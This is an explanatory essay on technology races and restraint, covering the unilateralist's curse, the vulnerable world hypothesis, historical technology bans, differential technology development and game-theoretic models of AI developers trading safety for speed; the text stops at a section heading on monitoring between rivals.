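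The main objection to the principle is that much progress began with people whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The article concedes that the principle might have done harm in the past, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against it. The reply is that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies put so much pressure on people to conform that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so the counterweight may no longer be needed. That seems right for science, but the principle then depends on a guess about how much pressure to conform exists in a given field. The guess matters least when a mistake would be irreversible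 and very large, since few of history's useful mavericks took that kind of risk.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

The fall from 40% to 37% seems to support a common excuse, that a party has no reason to hold back if its restraint makes so little difference.

Joseph Rotblat faced a version of this question before he went to Los Alamos. In 1939, according to Bostrom and colleagues, he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues after all, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb. (The article says that this triggered the British project, which seems to give him too much credit, given the part that Frisch and Peierls played.)

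The excuse is mistaken. Abstaining lowers the risk by only three points because the party was unlikely to go ahead in the first place. If a party has decided to act, changing its mind would lower the risk from 100% to 37%. Its choice makes little difference only when it is almost certain that at least one other party will act. For example, if each of the nine others had a 30% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so would be 96%, and the tenth party would add only four points by acting.

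So the excuse can be correct about marginal risk, the risk that one party's own choice adds, but only if somebody else is very likely to act and the harm is the same whoever acts and whenever they do it. Publishing a secret that another laboratory will publish next week nearly meets these conditions.

A developer that goes ahead alongside a rival usually adds to the risk. If each has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk rises from 20% to 36% when the second joins. Some developers argue that they would be more careful than whoever took their place. But if their own risk is 10% and the rival's is 20%, the total is 28% when both go ahead, which is higher than if only the rival did. Going ahead helps only if it makes the rival stop or become much safer. It may do the opposite, as York thought American hydrogen bomb tests did.

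Restraint can change what others do, too. If holding back leads the rival to hold back half the time, the average risk falls by 26 points, from 36% to 10%, compared with 16 points if the rival takes no notice. But restraint could also encourage a rival that had given up on catching the leader to try again. Anyone who says that "someone else will" therefore has to forecast what the others will do after seeing one party stop.

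The excuse that someone else will do it anyway is weakest when every party relies on it. Suppose ten laboratories would all prefer that a certain experiment never happen, but each goes ahead because it is sure that another will. Each is right that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Yet the experiment happens only because they all expect it to, and it wouldn't happen if they all expected restraint. The excuse may be sound if at least one capable party would go ahead even if it were confident that nobody else would. Otherwise, the laboratories have a coordination problem, and one another's plans are poor evidence that the experiment is inevitable.

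The excuse that someone else will act anyway and the unilateralist's curse have opposite implications as the number of parties grows. More parties make it more likely that someone else will act, which seems to be a reason to care less about one's own restraint. But if many others could act and haven't, their restraint is evidence that acting is a mistake. It matters which situation a party is in, and a party that wants to go ahead may be tempted to assume that someone else will act.

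Delay can be valuable even when somebody else might act. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had estimated a 1% chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. If Germany had a 50% chance of testing a bomb in that time, waiting would have halved the chance of igniting the atmosphere, assuming that everyone then respected the answer. A 0.5% chance would have meant more than 11 million deaths on average. Bostrom suspects that the project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, to reduce the chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb.

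He also gives a reason not to trust such calculations too much. American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

### Whether every possible technology arrives

In 2009 Bostrom proposed a much broader claim, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg gives several examples in *Differential Technology Development*. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by rotating screws, and helicopters came a few centuries later. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane foresaw in 1923 that genetic engineering could improve human health, and doctors now use gene therapy. Charles Babbage designed a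 mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had completed most of one by 1991.

Sandberg accepts that nobody will ever build most possible machines, because there are far too many combinations of parts. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flying or curing a disease, which people can usually reach by several routes. Even so, a list of ideas that came true is weak evidence without a list of those that didn't. And because the conjecture has no deadline, no delay can count against it. Sandberg notes that engineers of Babbage's time could probably have made his machine, yet it took about 170 years. The "someone else will" argument requires that someone else is about to act, which doesn't follow from something being possible, or even inevitable in the long run.

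If the conjecture is roughly true, it matters a lot whether some possible technology is too dangerous to survive. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no ball can be put back. His main example is an alternative 1933 in which Szilard discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. It would be nearly impossible to keep this secret, because explaining the danger to other physicists would spread the knowledge.

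According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, nor can the world reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

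Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and they differ in how much one party can achieve by being careful.

| Source of the danger | Example | Effect of one party's caution |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from household materials | Almost none |
| Powerful parties have a strong incentive to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Perhaps very little |
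| Huge numbers of people gain from doing slight harm | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Almost none |
| A technology has a hidden danger that everybody underestimates | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Useful, unless less careful parties follow |

Bostrom's proposed remedies are drastic. States might need to watch everyone all the time to stop individuals from causing a catastrophe, for example through a device worn round the neck with cameras and microphones. Stopping states from causing one would require much stronger global governance. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of either remedy, which he considers familiar and outside the article's scope, but they are serious enough to affect the conclusion. A government with that much power over its citizens could itself become a catastrophe, and surveillance at home would not stop it from attacking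 another country.

Bostrom doesn't claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident that it is false. This is hard to dispute, because no known law makes destruction difficult, and the difficulty of making nuclear explosives was a fact about physics that nobody chose. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suggests a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which technologies that make destruction easy are extremely unlikely to appear. He also points out that physics alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a society is. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems, which vary with history. Vaccines can change them too, so a society can become less vulnerable to some dangers without giving up any knowledge.

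Bostrom suggests two additions to his metaphor of invention as drawing balls from an urn, which could otherwise imply that each invention is a separate draw by one person. Elastic bands between the balls, so that pulling out one drags others along, represent autocatalytic development. A crowd of prospectors all reaching in at once represents competition. When both are present, a developer's harmless invention may bring a dangerous one within a rival's reach.

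Technologies that build on one another may also become dangerous without a black ball or rivalry. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that useful inventions can accumulate until too much depends on too many things. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draught animals, while a modern one may need satellites, computer chips, internet connections and distant servers. If a system needs all 50 of its components to work, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the system has about a 40% chance of failing that year. Efficient systems tend to have few spares, so one failure can cause others.

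Manheim acknowledges that engineers can design against this, as they did with computer networks, and that the hypothesis fails if new technologies start to favour robustness. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible as a warning about neglected risks than as a claim that collapse is inevitable. Competition could make the neglect worse, because a firm that pays for spare capacity has higher costs than one that doesn't.

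### Which bans have worked

Sandberg reviews many attempts to ban or restrict technologies. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but software is easy to copy and send abroad. Governments have spent decades trying to suppress recreational drugs, which are still widely available. These efforts seem to have affected innovation mainly by drastically reducing scientific research on the drugs, while criminals went on developing new ones.

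Other restrictions were more successful. Music companies kept consumers from getting digital audio tape recorders that could make high-quality copies. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and few people have wanted it. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them on the battlefield, although armies have since developed lasers that dazzle. Treaties, political pressure and control of nuclear materials have kept the number of nuclear-armed states to nine.

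Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are large, and when many parties are involved. Strategic interdependence helps explain these conditions. Visible equipment lets each party check whether the others are complying, low demand leaves little to gain from cheating, and a single authority means the parties don't have to guess one another's plans.

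The examples can suggest explanations but cannot provide a success rate, because Sandberg chose them and they vary so much in importance. Some of the successes also required little restraint. The 1977 treaty against hostile weather modification has held, but nobody has yet made the technology effective enough to be useful in war. Nuclear weapons are a much better test, because many more states could have built them and had some reason to. Biological weapons are a weaker example of success than Sandberg suggests. He credits a taboo and general political agreement with limiting their spread, but the Soviet programme grew to dozens of facilities despite both.

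He writes that "none of the bans have been watertight". How much this matters depends on the technology. A few illegal tape recorders do little harm, and a few extra nuclear powers have been bad but survivable so far. But if a thousand people could each make a weapon at home, and a ban stopped each of them with 99.9% reliability, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of them would make it.

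### Changing the order of inventions

Even if bans don't fully stop a technology, people may be able to affect which technologies come first. Bostrom proposed this in 2002, and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned it into a principle for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022). They recommend delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Risk-reducing technologies include safety technologies, which make another technology less harmful, such as carbon capture at a power station. Defensive technologies, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks, reduce harm without changing the technology that causes it. Substitutes, such as solar power, provide the same benefit with less danger.

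The principle is compatible with the completion conjecture, because a world that will eventually have both a disease and its vaccine is better off getting the vaccine first. Sandberg points out that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages. If they had, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that Europeans brought.

Solar power shows that a technology can be sped up deliberately. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut it by nearly 90%. Early support, when panels were expensive, helped make them cheap enough to spread without it. The Manhattan Project also sped up a technology, perhaps by a decade or more, but it took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget, which is rarely available for protective research.

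The unilateralist's curse becomes an advantage when the project is protective. If each of ten funders independently has a 20% chance of recognising a good protective project, there is an 89% chance that at least one will support it. One party can speed up a technology without the others' agreement, but slowing it down may require everyone to cooperate.

#### Can anyone tell which technologies are protective?

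People have often failed to foresee how a technology would be used or what effects it would have. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it in designing stealth bombers.

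Sandberg replies that prediction is unreliable but can still be useful. It is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists knew that a nuclear bomb would be much more destructive than a chemical one long before anyone could build it, because nuclear reactions release far more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for people to learn from experience. Quantum computers, for example, should eventually be able to break most current encryption, and cryptographers are already preparing replacements. Sandbrink and colleagues add that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, when its effects are plain, as with developing clean energy to replace fossil fuels.

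This answer is reasonable for specific, well-understood dangers, but less useful for inventions that are dangerous in combination, where no single developer can see the result. Early in a technology's life, people have little evidence about its effects. By the time they have plenty, powerful interests often depend on the technology.

Dual use, meaning that the same technology can both protect and harm, is the harder objection. Research on how a germ might become more infectious could help people prepare a vaccine or start a pandemic. A vaccine that spreads from animal to animal would be cheap and effective, but it might get out of control. When technologies build on one another, a defence may depend on the dangerous technology it protects against, so slowing down that technology could also slow down the defence.

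Sandberg recommends favouring technologies with a narrow purpose and a direct effect on the danger, and being wary of general-purpose ones. For example, a better test for dangerous DNA orders is likely to be safer than a better machine for making DNA. This seems sensible, though it rules out many of the most powerful technologies, which are the ones developers race to build.

Sandberg thinks methods for making powerful AI safe should arrive before powerful AI does. But he also describes an argument that safe, superintelligent AI could protect people from other dangers, so delaying it carries risk too. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on numbers nobody knows. If the other dangers that AI could remove carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, and it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that. If they carry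 a 1% risk each year, the delay adds almost ten points. A developer who wants to go fast has a reason to prefer the second estimate, much as Maxim had a reason to think his gun would bring peace.

#### Who would pay for it?

Nielsen objects that markets provide too little protective technology, because it often benefits everyone, including people who didn't pay for it. A policy that relies on altruistic researchers and funders will be weak against one that makes money. One of his suggestions is to tax developers for the dangers they create, like a carbon tax. This tax is a larger version of the fine in the airline example, but it is harder to set because someone has to put a price on a disaster that hasn't happened.

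In the airline example, it also matters which kind of protection people speed up. If a better machine cuts the cost of screening from 170 to 130, each airline will screen whatever it expects its partner to do, and the coordination problem disappears. If a stronger aircraft instead reduces the loss from a bomb from 1,000 to 800, the most an airline should pay for screening falls to 160 if its partner screens and 112 if it doesn't. Screening still costs 170, so two airlines that had both been screening will stop, and the average cost to each rises from 170 to 352.

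## Models of races that trade safety for speed, 2013 to 2026

The airlines in the last section weren't racing, so a careful airline lost only the cost of screening. In a technology race, a careful developer can also lose the lead. Since 2013 researchers have built several mathematical models of this trade-off, most of them with AI in mind. In most of the models, competition can lead sensible developers to take risks they would avoid if they were alone. Their results differ on whether more rivals, a narrower lead or better information increases the risk, mostly because they use different assumptions.

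### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If μ is 2, capability can add up to twice as much to a team's score as dropping every precaution. If μ is close to 0, capability hardly matters and the team with the lowest safety level wins.

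The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losing teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish their AI. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". A rival's success is therefore as good as the team's own when enmity is 0, and as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

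Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). With two teams, enmity *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

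Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
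| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks here, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

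Information can increase the danger by showing teams that they are in a close race. Suppose that everyone knows all the capabilities, enmity is 1, and the strongest team leads the next by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the second team would overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.7, because it prefers a nearly 70% chance of its own success to a rival's victory. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where overtaking is no longer worthwhile. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 gives an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 would allow complete safety. Teams that don't know who is ahead can't tell whether the race is close, so they don't cut their precautions this far.

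When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. As skill becomes more important, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance of a close finish, so full information is the most dangerous case in the table. The order can reverse when skill and enmity both matter little. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the danger is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both know everything.

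This result doesn't justify secrecy in general. The teams in the model can't make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement needs. The safest case also requires that teams not know their own abilities. This assumption fit AI research fairly well in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was, but it fits less well for companies that test their models against their rivals' on public benchmarks.

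The effect of information depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins, because a small difference in safety is then enough to decide a close race. The model leaves out autocatalytic development. Each team's capability is set once, and nothing the team builds increases it.

### When a close race is safer

In that model a narrow lead is always bad when everyone can see it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a different conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where states can wait. Each of two states has a knowledge level from 1 to 3. In every period, each has the same fixed chance of moving up a level and decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. A state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. Deployment may win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hurts both states. At level 3 the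 technology is completely safe.

In one example, each attempt with a state's most advanced version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1% for a version one level below that. A state at level 1 has only the 11% option, but at level 2 it can get the same performance at a 1% risk. Catching up therefore makes the race safer if the trailing state was already willing to take the 11% risk. It will be willing if losing would be very bad for it and its crude version has a reasonable chance of working. Otherwise it waits, and a narrower gap is more dangerous because both states may then try to deploy first.

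It is worthwhile for tied states to deploy the weaker version if the chance that this ends the race, multiplied by half the enmity, exceeds the chance of disaster. If both wait, each will lose the race half the time, so its expected loss is half the enmity, on a scale where a disaster is a loss of 1. Deploying has some chance of ending the race immediately, which removes that expected loss. If the chance of ending the race is 12% and enmity is 0.6, the product is 3.6%, which is more than the 1% chance of disaster, so the states deploy. If enmity is 0.1, the product is 0.6%, and both wait until the technology is safe.

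This suggests that an outside power could make a bitter race safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of that advice and think reducing enmity may work better. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards of being ahead are large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow.

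Safer technology can also backfire, as stronger aircraft did for the airlines. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, if each attempt with the most advanced version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the states can settle on not using it until they reach level 3. Below about 17%, they use it at every stage. Safety research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further reductions would help, because the states would already be using it at every stage.

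All these results assume that leaders and laggards learn at the same fixed rate. If a lead compounded instead, a laggard would have less chance of catching up by waiting. It might then gamble sooner or, if it was far enough behind, stop competing. So it isn't clear from this model whether technology that speeds itself up would make the race more or less dangerous.

### Overestimating and underestimating a rival

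States in the Stafford model can see how far their rival has got, which the Americans couldn't do with Germany in 1943. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, return to the earlier set-up, where a state's score is its capability minus its safety, but allow the state with the lower score to win by luck. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 50.

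More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since there is more to gain from cutting corners. Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. In the main example, knowing them makes the race more dangerous than keeping them private only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, weak states learn that they are far behind and become more careful, while close rivals have less reason to take risks for a small advantage. This weakens the earlier argument that information is dangerous, because research on a new technology often depends a good deal on luck, which makes the race less decisive.

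A leader that overestimates its rival can take more risk than it needs to win. Suppose the highest score always wins, enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead. If it knows the size of its lead, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If it thinks its lead is only 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which doubles the chance of disaster to 80% even though it would have won anyway.

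Suppose the lead is really 0.2 but the leader thinks it is 0.6. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.6, and a rival that knows the truth can win with a level just under 0.4. By underestimating its rival, the leader loses the race but also lowers the chance of disaster to about 60%, compared with 80% if both had known how close they were.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example of each mistake. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The American air force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviets had four, but it already had 40.

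The United States made the opposite mistake about satellites. Its government underestimated the Soviet programme, so President Eisenhower put little emphasis on speed. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans rushed to respond. An attempt in December failed, and they launched a satellite in January 1958.

The missile example is weaker than it looks because the United States built most of the more than 1,000 missiles it had by 1965 after discovering that it had overestimated the Soviets. That mistake may explain why the build-up began, but not most of its size. The examples also go beyond the formal model, in which states may not know a particular rival's capability but judge the odds correctly. The model fixes each state's capability at the start, so technology doesn't speed itself up here either.

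### When unsafe development spreads

Real companies may simply copy competitors who are doing well rather than work out an equilibrium. The Anh Han and colleagues built a model on this idea using evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) explains and extends the model.

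Pairs of developers race to complete a set number of steps. A safe developer loses a small amount at each step. An unsafe one avoids this loss and works *s* times as fast, but has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. The first to finish gets a large prize, which the two share if they tie.

When the prize is large and close, the small costs hardly matter. Suppose two safe developers each earn half a prize in a given time. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize and finishes sooner, so it earns (1 − *p*)*s* on average in the same time, while its safe rival earns almost nothing. Two unsafe developers earn (1 − *p*)*s*/2 each.

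Developers as a group are better off being safe if (1 − *p*)*s* is below 1. But safety spreads only if it does better than unsafe development in a population split evenly between the two, which requires (1 − *p*)*s* to be below one-third. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), everyone would be better off safe once the danger, *p*, exceeds 33%, but unsafe development still takes over unless the danger exceeds 78%. If unsafe work is three times as fast, those thresholds are 67% and 89%.

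Even the 78% limit exists only because a disaster ruins the developer that took the risk and spares the others. If a disaster wiped out everyone's gains, unsafe developers would still earn more than safe ones whenever no disaster occurred, so copying successful developers would spread unsafe development at any level of danger. Imitation is therefore much worse when the risk is shared than it is in this model.

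The problem can reverse when the prize is far off and companies depend on everyday sales. Suppose that unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and customers have a 50% chance of discovering it and refusing to buy. With the costs and benefits in the simulations, safe development spreads even when the danger is tiny, although developers would earn more as a group by being unsafe if it were below a third. Here regulation that enforced more safety would reduce their earnings. (This counts only the developers' own gains and losses.)

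Cimpeanu and colleagues also varied which developers compete with and copy each other. Arranging the developers in a regular grid made little difference. Unsafe development became much less common when a few developers had far more connections than the rest, which suggests that regulators could concentrate on those few. This result may apply to an industry with hundreds of companies, but it is less relevant to a race between three or four leading laboratories. The speed advantage stays constant in the model, so progress does not accelerate.

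The simulated developers are also either always safe or always unsafe. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models and people played a similar game, in which an unsafe move covered 1.5 steps and a safe one covered 1. The language models tended towards extreme policies and the people varied more, so all-or-nothing strategies may describe human developers poorly.

### How many competitors

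In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how the number of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects the danger. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and both the pace and the danger increase.

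When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though AGI has become a bad bet for them. Dziuda explains that they do so "because other firms are racing" (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten firms, AGI is worth 1,000 to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm 500 whether or not it took part. If the chance of disaster is 30%, each firm can expect to lose 80. A firm that drops out gives up its chance of the prize. If its departure lowers the chance of disaster only to 28%, it can expect to lose 140, so it stays. The "someone else will" excuse is correct for each firm here, although all ten would be better off if nobody built AGI.

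Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always speed up development. They can also reduce the danger when there are few firms, because those firms spend enough of them on safety, but they increase it when there are many. Limits on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry more dangerous. A firm that convincingly commits to going slowly may also lead its rivals to slow down. These results depend on how firms divide their resources and do not require technology to speed itself up.

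One of the three had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of players a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In its model, the technology causes a catastrophe if any player goes beyond an unknown limit, so the risk depends only on the most reckless player. A more careful player can match that player without adding any danger, so all players end up equally reckless. The benefit of going slightly beyond the others is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with more players. Two players are therefore the worst case if the prize is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe.

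These models describe different kinds of danger. Polborn's model fits a danger such as igniting the atmosphere, where a tenth country testing the same bomb adds no risk. If each laboratory can have its own accident, a tenth laboratory adds another chance of disaster. AI probably involves both kinds of danger, since a flaw in a method that every company uses would affect them all, while a careless release might be one company's mistake. Having fewer competitors would reduce the second danger but not necessarily the first.

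Competition can even make firms too cautious. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a firm may delay releasing a product to learn from its rivals' experience, and that too few firms may enter the market as a result. Firms are more likely to rush instead when their technologies are more alike.

### A race with technology that speeds itself up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) includes the acceleration that the other models leave out. In the model, three laboratories start with AI that can automate engineering and use it to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end, research with the same computing power is ten times as productive as at the start. At racing speed this takes 18 months. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes only 3.

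Danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Three quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months, when racing laboratories have had little time to learn about safety. If all the laboratories followed the shared rule that was best for them as a group, the process would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75%, which are not forecasts, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then sets the strength of the competition so that the laboratories choose that speed. The model is used to calculate how much slower they would go under a common rule, and how much each cause of the race contributes to the difference in speed. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the commercial prize. The rest arises because each laboratory counts only its own share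 of the danger it creates. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for less of the difference.

The main results would hold for any relationship between capability and research speed, so the laboratories would race even if AI did not speed up research. The acceleration mostly affects when the danger comes, by compressing the most dangerous half of the progress into a few months. The results support the claim that autocatalysis can make a race more dangerous, but not that it causes the race.

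Spillovers matter more for whether the laboratories race. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the speed of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some results private. Gan also finds that if one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Unilateral restraint therefore looks less promising than in the model of market structure, though it has some effect in both.

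### Which game describes AI

People who call AI an arms race often have something like the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would bring a decisive military and economic advantage. On this view, the United States must stay ahead of China, because an authoritarian country that won could dominate everyone else. American restraint would only make it easier for China to win.

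Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman disagree in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arguing that if superintelligence would give such an advantage, racing to build it would be extremely dangerous. A country that expected to lose might start a war to stop its rival. The racers might lose control of what they built. Even a democracy that won might not remain one, because its government would have so much power. A country that understood these risks would prefer joint restraint to winning a race, and would race only if it believed its rival would. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

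The two-developer example, with larger stakes, can show where these views differ. Suppose each country gets 50 if both show restraint. The winner of a race gets 100 and the loser gets −100, because the winner can then dominate it. Each country loses 400 in a disaster. If both race at the same speed, each is equally likely to win. The table gives one country's average payoff.

| Chance of disaster per fast country | Both careful | Fast against a careful rival | Careful against a fast rival | Both fast |
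|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 75 | −115 | −39 |
| 15% | 50 | 25 | −145 | −111 |
| 30% | 50 | −50 | −190 | −204 |

At 5%, racing is better whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. At 15%, each country prefers to do what the other does, which is a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman argue. At 30%, being careful is better even if the rival races. The boundaries between these cases, 10% and 25%, depend on the payoffs. If the loser got 0 instead of −100, the trust dilemma would exist only between 10% and about 11%. The trust dilemma in this example therefore depends on a fear of losing as well as a dangerous technology.

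Few writers defend the possibility in the last row. Grace (2023) comes closest, arguing that the best choice for a single developer may be to go slowly. That depends on how much safety a slower pace brings, whether one party's safety work protects the others, how badly the loser fares and how much danger each extra racer adds. The argument is a good objection to treating AI as an ordinary arms race, in which a country that arms alone is normally safer than one that doesn't. But it holds only if the danger is high and losing is bearable, which supporters of racing deny.

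In other models, too, the game depends on the level of risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), low risk forces firms to race, while in a middle range both racing and restraint are equilibria. Stafford and colleagues find a similar middle range, where states hold back only if they expect their rival to. Their main results assume that the states choose the safest equilibrium available. Polborn's model gives less reason for optimism, because maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, and it is the only one if small advantages are decisive enough.

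The main weakness of *The Manhattan Trap* is that its argument depends on governments believing in the danger. Katzke and Futerman need to show that racing against a careful rival would be worse than joint restraint. Showing that a race would be terrible for both sides is not enough, since that is also true of the prisoner's dilemma. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 5% would reject the stronger claim, and a rival that puts it at 15% but knows the first government's view would have to race too.

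The prisoner's dilemma reading usually treats the race as a single choice that each side makes without seeing the other's, but developing a powerful AI takes months or years, and a country may be able to respond if its rival speeds up. The reading also treats each country as one decision-maker, although several American companies are racing one another and would have some reason to hurry even if China stopped.

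Even if Katzke and Futerman are right, trust may be hard to achieve. At 15%, a country should hold back only if it is at least 58% sure that its rival will too, and it may have no way to check.

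## When rivals can stop: monitoring, trust and a laboratory experiment, 2026

Being able to check on a rival matters most when a party can still change course. In several of the models in the last section, each side makes one choice and then waits for the result. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and decide at every moment whether to go on. Fudenberg and Koh wanted to know why a pause is hard to arrange among AI companies, even though some of the companies' chiefs say they would pause if their rivals did.

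### The rule for stopping

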